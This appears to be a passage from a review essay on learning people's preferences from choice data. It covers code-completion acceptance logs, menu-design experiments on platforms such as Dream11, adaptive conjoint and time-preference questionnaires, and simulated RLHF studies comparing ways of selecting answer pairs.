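Code completion tools produce some of the largest logs of this kind. The tool suggests a few lines, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company accepted or rejected over six months. The best predictors of acceptance were how often the developer and the project had accepted suggestions before, how far apart the suggestions came, and which version of the programming software the developer was using. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

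Using such clues, Jiang and colleagues predicted acceptance before the suggestion appeared, with 92% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. By Fano's inequality, someone who already has those clues can learn at most about 0.4 bits more from each acceptance or rejection. They consider the match between the code and the developer's intent the most important factor, but the log doesn't record intent. So the log is good for predicting whether developers will accept a suggestion, but much worse for inferring what they are trying to build.

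de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, describe a tool from the software company JetBrains. It showed only 31% of the completions it generated, and users accepted 31% of those, so more than two thirds of the completions never got a verdict. Many were out of date by the time they were ready, because the programmer had typed something else. JetBrains also uses filters that hide suggestions which users seem likely to reject. To train new filters, it has to switch off the old ones, since the log would otherwise lack the suggestions they hide. Users have a noticeably worse experience in the meantime, so the company collects less of this data. When de Moor and colleagues looked at cases the filters got wrong, they found that acceptance was often a matter of personal preference.

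Filters also make acceptance rates hard to interpret. GitHub reports that the May 2025 release of its Copilot edit suggestions showed 19% fewer suggestions and had a 23% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.81 × 1.23 ≈ 1.00). The tool had become better at withholding suggestions that programmers would reject, which is useful to them but doesn't mean that it had learned to produce more of the edits they wanted. GitHub had first tried to train this tool on finished code changes, which include almost none of the edits that programmers considered and dropped. The resulting model suggested edits too rarely, and GitHub had to record volunteers' editing sessions instead.

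Some logs record more than whether a person accepted a suggestion. Google tunes its internal completion models on corrections as well as acceptances and rejections, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025). Copilot Arena, which supplied data for *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), shows programmers two completions from different models, so each pick is a direct comparison.

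The coding tool Cursor has moved furthest from a passive log. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that its completion model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from what users accept. In a simplified version of the training, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion raises its expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jackson and colleagues expect the model to form an internal estimate of that chance, which would make it a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. Training requires suggestions sampled randomly from the current version of the model, so old logs are of little use. Cursor releases an updated version and collects users' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours.

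## Platform experiments that vary what customers are offered

A firm can remove a product to see what people buy instead, rather than waiting for it to run out. In *Effects of Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer describe experiments in which they removed top-selling products from a set of vending machines. Most customers bought something else. Some removals raised the machine operator's profit because people switched to products with lower wholesale costs, but manufacturers earned less.

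Removing one product at a time requires one experiment per product. With dozens of products, each removal also changes the sales of the others so little that the effect is hard to detect.

### Six menus for eight designs

Yu and colleagues propose a design that needs far fewer menus. The firm numbers its items and writes the numbers in binary. For each binary digit, it offers one menu of the items that have a 1 in that place and another of the items that have a 0. It also offers a control menu of all the items. Eight bridge designs need three digits, so the firm offers six menus plus the control.

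| Menu | Designs offered |
| --- | --- |
| Control | all eight |
| First digit is 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| First digit is 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| Second digit is 1 | 010, 011, 110, 111 |
| Second digit is 0 | 000, 001, 100, 101 |
| Third digit is 1 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |
| Third digit is 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 |

The binary codes of any two designs differ in at least one digit, so each design appears on some menu without the other. For example, 101 and 111 differ only in the second digit. The menu of designs whose second digit is 1 includes 111 but not 101, and the menu of designs whose second digit is 0 includes 101 but not 111. A thousand designs need only 20 menus plus the control.

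The firm then measures how much each design's share grows when others are missing. Suppose 101 and 111 are both arches, and every engineer who wants an arch would take either one. When the firm offers all eight designs, each gets 10% of the picks, and 20% of engineers pick nothing. When it offers only 000, 001, 100 and 101, the shares of the first three rise to 14% and the share of engineers who pick nothing rises to 29%, all increases by a factor of 1.43. But the share of 101 rises from 10% to 29%, a factor of 2.86. Yu and colleagues call this ratio the boost factor.

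The larger boost means 101 has a close substitute among the four missing designs. On the menu of designs that start with 1, all the shares rise by the same factor, so 101 has no close substitute among the designs that start with 0. The same happens on the menu of designs that end in 1, which rules out the designs that end in 0. The only missing design left is 111, so it is the close substitute for 101.

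This reasoning relies on the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups of close substitutes, called nests. When an option disappears, the people who wanted it are more likely to switch to another option in its nest than the ordinary logit model predicts. Yu and colleagues prove that their menus reveal the nests correctly if people choose this way, the firm knows the exact shares, and no two nests get the same unusual boost by coincidence. Eight designs can be sorted into nests in 4,140 ways, and the six menus and the control are enough to find the right one.

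Observed shares are only estimates, and detecting small differences between them takes many customers. In one simulated example with 16 items in five nests, a version of the method that tolerates some errors got the nests wrong with 1,000 customers per menu but right with about 20,000 or more.

### Why adapting would save little

The firm selects all these menus before it sees any choices. Yu and colleagues prove that adapting later menus to earlier choices can't reduce the number of menus by much.

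If every menu contains either both of two designs or neither, a model where they are close substitutes and a model where they aren't can predict exactly the same shares on every menu. So for every pair of designs, any method, adaptive or not, has to include a menu that shows one without the other. Each menu splits the designs into those shown and those left out, so at least half of the largest group that earlier menus haven't separated stays together. Eight designs therefore need at least three menus, and n items need at least log₂ n, rounded up. The fixed experimental design uses twice that many, so adapting could at best halve the number of menus.

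Adaptation mattered much more in Jamieson and Nowak's problem of ranking objects for one person, because the most useful pair to show next depended on the earlier picks. On a platform, each menu shows the firm what share of customers chose each item, and those shares don't change which pairs it has to separate. Fixed menus can also run at the same time in different shops or groups of users, while an adaptive firm has to wait for one result before it picks the next menu.

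The lower bound is only on the number of menus, so an adaptive design might still need fewer customers, for example by moving them away from menus whose results are already clear.

The choice of menus makes a larger difference. Yu and colleagues compared their design with an earlier one that shows only two or three items at a time. When they applied the earlier method of finding nests to data from their own half-size menus, prediction error fell by as much as 46%.

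### Designed menus against random ones

If a firm with 16 items offers eight random menus of eight items each, there is about an 8% chance that a given item never appears without a given other item. The binary design also uses eight menus, but it ensures that every item appears at least once without each other item.

In the simulations with ten items, the designed menus reduced error by up to 5.5%. The simulated customers chose according to ranked lists, so every model Yu and colleagues fitted was somewhat wrong. The designed menus had the clearest advantage with only 300 or 750 customers. With 3,000 or 6,000 customers, designs with 300 or 600 random menus did better, because some of the models had too many parameters to estimate from nine menus.

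Designed menus did better when the fitted model was correct. In simulations with 16 items, they reduced error by up to 16.9% compared with the same number of random menus. With up to 9,000 customers, they also outperformed a design that gave every customer a new random menu. But when Yu and colleagues simulated up to 140,000 customers choosing among eight items, designs with many random menus eventually did better, again because the few designed menus couldn't identify all the parameters.

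A few well-chosen menus are best when data is scarce or the firm knows what kind of model to fit. Offering a wide variety of menus is more useful when the firm has plenty of data but no reliable model, if it can manage hundreds of them.

### The Dream11 experiment

Yu and colleagues ran their experiment on Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform. Its users assembled imaginary teams of real players for a match and entered contests, often for money, and won if their players did well. The experiment lasted 21 days in spring 2025 and covered about 70 million users. Half were a control group who saw every type of contest. Dream11 divided the other 35 million among 14 experimental menus, with about 2.5 million users each.

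The experiment varied 72 contest types. Seven binary digits are enough to number them, and two menus for each digit makes 14 menus, each with about 36 types removed. Dream11's managers checked every menu by hand before the experiment began, so hundreds of random menus would have been hard to use even on a digital platform.

To test the nests, Yu and colleagues fitted choice models to the earlier days and predicted the shares on later days. Their nested model consistently beat the ordinary logit model and generally beat a nested model whose nests grouped contests with similar features, such as entry fee and size. During the first half of the experiment, their nested model had the lowest error of all the methods. After that, no method beat assuming that each contest would keep its past share on the same menu. The later days had the same 15 menus, so this doesn't test how well the nests predict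 choices from new menus.

Some of the nests would have been hard to guess. One contained a two-person contest with a 21-rupee fee and a ten-person contest with a 36-rupee fee. In both, half the entrants won something and the prizes totaled 83% of the fees. Another contained single-winner contests with fees from 89 to 1,150 rupees, which Yu and colleagues think attract heavy users who care more about the top prize than the fee.

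A third nest included a 500-person contest with 225 winners and a 21-person contest with nine. The chance of winning was almost the same, 45% and 43%, but the larger contest paid out 75% of its fees and the smaller one 86%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a large number of winners may attract users even when it doesn't improve their chances. If so, the experiment revealed what makes a contest look good, which is the part of a human model that worried Kumar and Garrabrant most. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the researchers proposed it after seeing the nests, which changed from day to day, and they warn that other groupings might fit equally well.

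A second test on the same contests is unlikely. India banned real-money games such as Dream11's in August 2025, according to Mint's *In a big setback for gaming firms, SC upholds 28% GST*.

### What a firm can learn from one customer

A firm that only wants a profitable menu may not need to know which products are close substitutes. Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues calculate how much such a firm can gain from a very small experiment, even one with a single customer. They assume the logit model and measure the worst-case loss, which is the most revenue per customer the firm could lose by not offering the best menu.

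Suppose a firm earns $10 million from a striking bridge and about $5 million from each of several plain ones, and knows nothing about what engineers like. If it offers only the striking bridge, it may miss out on about $5 million from engineers who would only have bought a plain one. If it offers every bridge, it may also miss out on about $5 million, because engineers who would otherwise have bought the striking bridge may choose a plain one.

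Now suppose the firm first shows the striking bridge alone to one engineer. If the engineer buys it, the firm offers only that bridge from then on. If not, it offers everything. This reduces the worst-case loss by 87.5%, to $0.625 million.

One of the worst cases is when a quarter of engineers would buy the striking bridge if it were the only option, but all of them would buy something from the full menu, nearly always a plain bridge. The firm then earns $5 million per engineer from the full menu and $2.5 million from the striking bridge alone. It makes the wrong decision only if the first engineer buys, which happens one time in four, so its average loss is a quarter of the $2.5 million difference, or $625,000 per engineer.

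The benefit depends on the revenues. The table shows worst-case losses in millions of dollars when there are many bridges and the best one earns $10 million. The last column is for a firm that shows one experimental menu to an unlimited number of customers.

| Revenues | No data | One customer | Reduction | Unlimited customers, one menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at 10, the rest near 5 | 5 | 0.63 | 87.5% | 0 |
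| Half near 10, half near 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 67% | 0 |
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Half near 10, half near 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, the cheap bridges earn so little that one engineer's refusal doesn't justify adding them, so the firm does best to ignore the answer and offer only the expensive ones. If it asks 400 engineers instead of one, the worst-case loss falls to about $0.25 million or less. When revenues are evenly spaced, asking one customer gives the firm most of the benefit it could get from asking any number of customers with the same menu.

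The best policies in the one-customer case use only whether the customer bought something, which is at most one bit of information. Achieving an 87.5% reduction with that little information fits with Mao and colleagues' point that limiting the amount of information doesn't limit how useful it can be.

Reducing the worst-case loss to zero is much harder. It takes n − 1 distinct menus for n products, and every product except the cheapest must appear on at least one menu without any cheaper product. Otherwise, a cheaper product may be so popular that almost nobody picks the more expensive one, and the firm can't tell how well the expensive one would sell if the cheaper one weren't offered. With four bridges, the firm could show each of the three most expensive ones alone, or it could start with the most expensive and add the next two one at a time.

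By this count, 72 contest types would need 71 menus, while Yu and colleagues used 14. The two results make different assumptions about data. Yu and colleagues' guarantee requires exact shares or enough customers to measure them accurately. For any number of customers, Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues allow preferences so lopsided that there are too few customers to measure the rare choices. Under the logit model, a single menu of every option would be enough if preferences were fixed and the number of customers were unlimited.

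### Deciding without finding out everything

Making a good decision can take much less information than fully reconstructing what people want, because many different preferences lead to the same decision. In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025) study this for linear optimization, where each decision is scored by a weighted sum and some of the weights are unknown. They find that a small, well-chosen dataset can often determine the best decision completely. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that data is sufficient exactly when any two possibilities it can't distinguish have the same best decision.

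The same idea applies to the engineer with eight possible goals. Suppose only two designs can get planning permission, and the only difference is that one is cheaper to build and the other is cheaper to maintain. A solver then needs only one error-free pick from the engineer to choose the right bridge, even though two of its three bits of uncertainty remain. It still won't know whether the engineer wants piers in the river or likes striking bridges. That information becomes useful again if a third design gets permission.

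A firm's choice of what to offer also depends on its own goal. Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues' method finds menus that earn the firm a lot, and these might leave out a cheaper product that a customer would have preferred.

### What experimenting costs

A platform loses revenue whenever it shows a customer an experimental menu instead of its most profitable one. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) calls the goals of earning and learning inherently misaligned, because more precise estimates require more exploration. Zuo and Qin calculate how much revenue a seller has to give up to reach a given precision in *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization*.

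A week-long experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba covered more than 10 million customer visits. One method of choosing which products to display earned 5.17 yuan per visit, and the other earned 4.04. Each visit that got the worse method therefore cost the company 1.13 yuan on average.

A shop can sometimes compare displays without changing what it offers. Suppose it can display up to two products at a time. Products A and B earn $4 per sale and C earns $1, and a customer is equally likely to choose any product on display or to buy nothing. The best display is A and B, which earns an average of $2.67 per customer. Under the logit model, the shop can also use sales from this display to work out how much A or B would earn alone.

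But those sales contain no information about C. To find out what would happen if it added C to a display of A, the shop has to display C to some customers. Displaying C with A costs the shop $1 per customer compared with the best display, and displaying C alone costs $2.17. Displaying C with A gives almost twice as much information about C for each dollar lost.

In costly cases like this one, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the revenue the shop gives up. If the shop already has plenty of data on A and B, estimating the effect of adding C costs about $139 for a standard error of 4 cents and about $556 for 2 cents.

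Zuo and Qin also ran simulations based on booking records from four destinations on the travel site Expedia. They considered 16 changes, each adding a second hotel to a menu of one. Half were free to evaluate and half were costly. But the seller first needs a pilot to estimate which menus are cheap and informative. In simulations with 20,000 customers in the pilot and 5,000 in the main experiment, the pilot caused 94% to 97% of the lost revenue.

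A platform that adapts its offers to customers' choices must still lose some revenue to estimate differences between products accurately. For two products shown one at a time, Zuo and Qin prove that under any policy, the worst-case error in estimating the difference in revenue is at least proportional to 1/√(1 + lost revenue). Even a policy designed only to earn money loses revenue on the order of √T over T customers in the worst case, because it has to find out which product sells better.

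For a platform with a million customers, √T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, it can experiment on about 1,000 customers while keeping its losses at about the same order of magnitude, and get an error of about 3% of the highest revenue per sale. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 10,000 experimental customers and increases the losses about tenfold. A solver faces a similar trade-off, but its losses come from showing people designs they like less.

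### From populations to one person

These experiments measure how populations choose. A boost factor compares the choices of two groups of users, so it can't be calculated from a single user's choices. Dream11 could learn that two contests are close substitutes without knowing whether a particular user likes either of them. As in Caradonna and Turansick's example with four transport policies, the shares also don't reveal how often the same person holds different preferences together.

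A solver can still use population data to learn which preferences are common before a new person makes any choices. It would have to get the remaining bits of information about that person's preferences from their own choices.

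## Experiments that question individuals adaptively

Someone has to question the person to get those remaining bits. Market researchers do this with choice-based conjoint analysis, in which a respondent repeatedly picks one of several versions of a product with different features. The researchers then use the picks to estimate a weight for each feature. Most of these questionnaires give everyone the same questions, or random ones, but some are adaptive.

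Researchers often test such questionnaires first on simulated respondents, whose true weights they know. This lets them measure the error in an estimate directly. When they test on real people, they measure how well the estimates predict other choices, because nobody knows a real person's true weights.

### Cutting down the possible weights

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) treats the weights a respondent gives to product features as a point in space. With two features, the space is a plane, and each choice between two products rules out everything on one side of a line. The next line should cut through the middle of the remaining area, across its longest direction, because the weights are least certain along that direction. A question with four products divides the remaining space into four roughly equal parts.

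They tried this on simulated respondents who answered 16 questions with four options each. The table gives the average error, as a fraction of the average weight, for respondents with widely varying tastes. "Fixed" questions are a standard balanced set given to everyone.

| Mistakes | Estimate uses | Random questions | Fixed questions | Adaptive questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few | Only the person's own picks | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
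| Few | Other people's picks too | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Many | Only the person's own picks | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Many | Other people's picks too | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

In the first row, adaptive questions reduce the error by a third compared with random ones, a large gain and about what the simulations showed for going from 8 questions to 24. The gain nearly disappears in the second row, where the estimates also draw on what other respondents picked. Random questions differ from person to person, so together they cover a wide range of comparisons, and the population's tastes supply much of the information missing from one person's picks. In the last row, adaptive questions do slightly worse than random ones. The first and third rows correspond to a solver with a single user, and the second and fourth to a solver with millions.

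The method was also usable in practice. When 354 prospective students used it to choose between executive education programmes, 95% of those who began the 12 questions finished them. The business school needed a single questionnaire, so there was no comparison group. Toubia and colleagues did check that the menus were well balanced, meaning that each option was equally likely to be picked. Estimates from the early picks predicted later ones no better than chance, as they should with balanced menus, but someone clicking at random would have produced the same pattern.

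### When an early answer is wrong

This method treats every pick as correct, so early mistakes can cause large errors. In the earlier halving search for a cost limit between 0 and 100 million dollars, suppose the engineer's true limit is 30 million. The engineer mistakenly accepts the first offer, at 50 million, then correctly rejects the next six. The solver then estimates the limit at just above 50 million, about 20 million too high. The same mistake on the last of the seven offers would have led to an error of less than 2 million.

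If the limit were between 50 and 100 million, with every value equally likely, six rejections in a row would happen in only one in 64 searches, so they should have cast doubt on that range. But a solver that treats every answer as correct can't take this evidence into account.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, fix this by treating each pick as only partly reliable. Suppose people pick their true favourite from a menu of four 70% of the time. After each pick, the method assigns a 0.6 share of the probability to the possibilities that fit it and spreads the other 0.4 over the full set as it was before the pick. The fitting possibilities are a quarter of the full set, so their total probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, which matches the 70% accuracy. For J options and an accuracy of p, the first share is (Jp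 − 1)/(J − 1). No possibility's probability drops to zero, so later picks can make the true weights likely again. The updating rule that Pallone and colleagues use has the same property.

The method needs more computation because it has to consider every combination of answers that might be the trustworthy ones. After ten questions there are 1,024 combinations, so the researchers capped the calculation at one second per question.

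In simulations with eight questions, allowing for mistaken answers never made the results significantly worse and often improved them. A version that also started with a rough idea of the population's tastes had 8% to 23% less error than random questions, even when the estimates used other people's choices. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because the simulated method took its information about the population from the true values, which a real study would have to estimate from a pilot.

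### Two thousand wine drinkers

The same paper reports a test on 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A maker of bottle closures wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. Each person completed two questionnaires, usually one adaptive and one not. Each questionnaire had ten designed questions, with four wines per question. Later, they ranked six cases of wine for a lottery in which one entrant in 200 would win a case. The measure of accuracy was the correlation between this ranking and the ranking predicted from the estimated weights.

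| Respondents | Adaptive questionnaire | Correlation | Non-adaptive questionnaire | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia and New Zealand | Original method | 0.47 | Standard fixed set | 0.43 |
| Australia and New Zealand | Error-tolerant method | 0.48 | Fixed set tuned on a pilot | 0.45 |
| United States | Error-tolerant method | 0.30 | Fixed set tuned on a pilot | 0.29 |

The adaptive questionnaires were slightly ahead in every row, but in the smaller of the two American panels the fixed set did slightly better. Across all panels, both comparisons fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Because both questionnaires were the same length, the test measured the gain in accuracy but didn't directly measure how many questions could be saved.

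It also provides little evidence about whether error tolerance helped. A programming error gave 204 Australians both adaptive versions, which allowed a direct comparison. The error-tolerant version predicted better, but the difference could have been due to chance. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues took another approach to tolerating errors. They report that their adaptive questionnaires beat existing ones in simulations and with 500 people online.

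### Gambles and delayed payments

Economists use adaptive questions to measure attitudes to risk and delay. In one common model of delay, a payment of x dollars in t days is worth x × β × e^(−rt) dollars today, where β captures a general bias towards the present and r is a daily discount rate. With typical published values of β = 0.8 and r = 0.008, $100 in 30 days is worth about $63 now.

The standard way to measure these numbers is a price list. Each row offers a choice between two payments, one of which improves from row to row, and the person's answers show where they switch from one payment to the other. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues compared price lists with adaptive questions on an online panel. Their method uses the answers so far to select each question by D-optimality. They worked out every possible path through the questionnaire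 in advance, so the website only had to look up the next question. For 20 two-way questions, this takes a table of 1,048,575 rows.

For delay, 150 people answered 20 adaptive questions and 146 people answered price lists with 75 choices. Everyone had first stated the amounts that would make them indifferent in eight other questions. Both methods predicted these amounts equally well. The adaptive method required almost three quarters fewer choices and took significantly less time, though rows in a list are quicker to answer than separate questions.

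In the risk comparison, 125 people answered 16 adaptive questions, and 128 people marked their switching points on three price lists with 35 rows in total. The two methods took about the same time, and the adaptive method was significantly better at predicting how much people would pay for eight other gambles. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the adaptive group's estimates drew on everyone's answers, while the price-list estimates were calculated directly from each person's three switching points. The delay comparison isolates this effect better, because both groups' estimates used the same statistical method.

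Better measurement can change a study's conclusions. Toubia and colleagues describe a study of 244 homeowners in which price lists showed no difference in patience between people who owed more than their home was worth and people who didn't. The adaptive questions showed that the first group was more impatient and more biased towards the present.

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. DOSE works much like the five-step rule for choosing menus. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans who had money at stake, its estimates of attitudes to risk and delay were more accurate and more stable over time, and the questions were quicker to answer. Stability is useful evidence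 because an estimate that is mostly noise would change from one survey to the next. DOSE also found a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods did. An earlier paper, *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018), used DOSE to study how people feel about losses.

Imai and Camerer (2016), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, adaptively choose a different kind of question, which asks people to divide a sum between an earlier and a later date. Someone splitting $100 in whole dollars has 101 possible answers, so one answer can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between two options. They tested how quickly the method recovers known preferences from simulated answers, and also ran it online.

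### A simulated clinician

A recent medical example shows that it matters what an adaptive questionnaire is designed to find out. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) considers two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. Each helps with some symptoms and worsens others, so the better treatment depends on how a clinician weighs, say, tremor against memory problems. The clinician sees two possible outcomes for a patient, each described by 13 symptom scores, and chooses the better one.

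The researchers simulated the clinician's answers with a formula they wrote, which gives each symptom a weight, with some weights depending on the patient's age or sex. They based the patients and their outcomes on a real Parkinson's study.

They compared four ways of selecting questions: at random, to learn as much as possible about all of the clinician's preferences, to predict the clinician's judgements on the target patients' possible outcomes, and to learn which treatment the clinician would favour for those patients. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimated chance that the clinician would prefer the outcome of a patient on an agonist to that of a similar patient on levodopa. It covers a case where the treatments differ mildly.

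| Questions selected to learn about | 40 comparisons | 80 | 120 | 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 11.1 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| All the clinician's preferences | 11.5 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Judgements on likely outcomes | 10.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| The better treatment | 7.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Forty comparisons aimed at the treatment decision did about as well as 120 random ones, even though the first 20 were random under every method. The same was true when the treatments differed strongly. Over the first 40 comparisons, trying to learn everything about the clinician's preferences did no better than asking at random. In these simulations the agonist improved tremor and worsened cognition, so answers about other trade-offs, such as sleep against mood, helped little in deciding which drug was better. When the treatments had nearly identical effects,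 all three adaptive methods did about equally well and beat random questions.

The savings would probably be smaller with real clinicians, who disagree with one another and contradict themselves. Giordani and colleagues also point out that outcomes with many symptoms may be hard to compare in a single judgement. They say the next step is a test on real preference data.

### Answering to steer the next question

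People may also give wrong answers on purpose. With a fixed set of menus, experimenters can prevent this by drawing one menu at random and giving the person the option they picked from it, a method that Azrieli and colleagues studied. This may not work in an adaptive design, because an answer also affects which questions go into the draw.

Suppose a person values $100 in a month as much as $63 today. An experimenter offers a choice between the $100 in a month and $50 today. If the person chooses to wait, the next offer for today is higher, and if they take the money today, it is lower. After three questions, the experimenter picks one at random and pays out what the person chose.

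| Question | Offer to an honest person | Choice | Value today | Offer to a strategic person | Choice | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 | Wait | $63 | $50 | Wait | $63 |
| 2 | $75 | Take it | $75 | $75 | Wait | $63 |
| 3 | $62.50 | Wait | $63 | $87.50 | Take it | $87.50 |
| Average | | | $67 | | | $71 |

The strategic person gains about $4 on average by pretending to be patient on the second question. The experimenter wrongly concludes that $100 in a month is worth between $75 and $87.50 to this person.

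Toubia and colleagues describe two remedies. In the first, the experimenter draws the question that will determine the payment before the questionnaire starts, from all the questions that could come up, and keeps it secret. If it doesn't come up, the experimenter asks it at the end. In the example there are seven possible offers, from $12.50 to $87.50. Refusing $75 would now cost the person $12 if that offer was drawn, and gain them nothing if it wasn't, because answers no longer affect which offer counts. But when there are many possible questions, most answers are unlikely to affect the payment. If a questionnaire asks 20 out of a thousand, there is a 98% chance that the payment depends on the extra question at the end, so people have little reason to think hard about the others.

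The second remedy also draws the question in advance, but infers the person's choice from their other answers instead of asking them. Every answer then affects the payment. Answering honestly is a person's best strategy only if the model that makes the inference is good, and people have to trust that it is.

Toubia and colleagues used neither remedy in their own experiment. They paid one participant in 100 for a randomly drawn answer, so in principle people could have gained by steering the questions. They cite other researchers who think the problem may be more theoretical than practical, especially if nobody tells participants how the questions are selected. That seems plausible for a three-minute survey. But when MBA students answered these questions in another study, some took much longer than everyone else, apparently because they were calculating the expected value of each option.

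An engineer who works with the same solver every day has more time to notice how it reacts. The reward for a pick is also the next menu, rather than a lottery. If rejecting a 60-million-dollar bridge tends to bring up cheaper ones, an engineer who would pay 70 million may reject it to see what comes next, and the solver will underestimate the engineer's limit. An engineer who only wants the solver to find the best bridge has no reason to do this, since misleading it would lead to worse designs. The engineer is tempted to mislead the solver when their interests differ, for example because the solver's owner earns more from expensive bridges.

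## Simulations with language models

Studies with human participants rarely collect more than tens of thousands of choices, but training a chatbot can take hundreds of thousands. Researchers who study how to collect these choices therefore often use another language model to simulate the chooser. In these simulations, the solver is the chatbot in training, and the menu is a pair of answers to one prompt. Three studies from early 2026 used this approach, and their findings seem to conflict on whether selecting informative pairs is worth the effort.

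### A tenfold gain at Google DeepMind

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fit chatbots to people's preferences. People pick between pairs of answers, and developers use these picks to train a reward model. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with fewer picks. They trained a version of Google's Gemma model with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, maths and other subjects.

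The simulated chooser was another reward model, which Google had built on its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers and picked one according to the logit choice model, so it sometimes picked the one it had scored lower, mostly when the scores were close.

They compared four methods:

| Method | Pair on the menu | When the chatbot changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
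| Offline | Two random answers from the original chatbot | After all the picks are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest version | After every 25,600 picks |
| Online | Two at random out of 16 answers from the latest version | After every 64 picks |
| Information-directed | The most informative two out of 16 answers from the latest version | After every 64 picks |

To find the most informative pair, the last method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which scores the answers slightly differently. For every possible pair, it calculates the variance in the networks' predictions of how likely the first answer is to be picked. If half of the networks predict 90% and the other half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, it is zero, as it would be for the two bridges that differ only in their railings. One prompt asked whether a remark about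 drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Each trained chatbot then answered 1,000 new prompts. Its win rate is the average probability that the simulated chooser prefers its answer to the original chatbot's. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 picks to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

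This tenfold gain has two main sources. Going from offline to online mainly changes how soon the picks affect the chatbot, and going from online to information-directed mainly changes which pairs the chooser sees. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both changes bring large gains, but they show the gains as curves and don't give a number for either. Better selection of pairs must therefore account for less than a tenfold gain by itself. For example, if earlier updating had cut the number of picks from 200,000 to 60,000, selection would have contributed a factor of three.

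Updating can help even when nobody selects the pairs. As the chatbot improves, the menus contain better answers, and the reward model learns to tell good answers from very good ones. In offline training, it learns only from the original chatbot's answers, then has to score answers unlike any in its training data. Frequent updates also caused performance to collapse after a while. The researchers fixed this by adding a small constant to every training signal, a change unrelated to the menus.

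The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain at a million picks, but this is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each win-rate curve with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of picks, and a and b are constants that differ between methods. Extended far enough, the information-directed curve reaches a win rate at a million picks that the offline curve reaches at a billion. The offline data stop at 200,000, so that curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many picks as anyone tried.

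The result is also sensitive to b. The gain rises from tenfold at 20,000 picks to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If b were 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million picks would be about 230-fold. The formula assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. If offline training levelled off below that, it could not catch up with the information-directed method with any number of picks.

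### Random pairs that were hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which answers to show. Its four chatbots had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot directly on the picks, without a separate reward model. The current version of the chatbot wrote all the candidate answers, and a judge, either a reward model or one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, picked the better answer in each pair.

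Half of the runs used random pairs of answers. The other half used the prompts where the chatbot's answers were hardest to predict, and from those, the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Implied reward is a score that DPO calculates from the chatbot's own probabilities.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, chatbot and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Selection also made each cycle of collecting picks and updating the chatbot take 181 seconds instead of 9.

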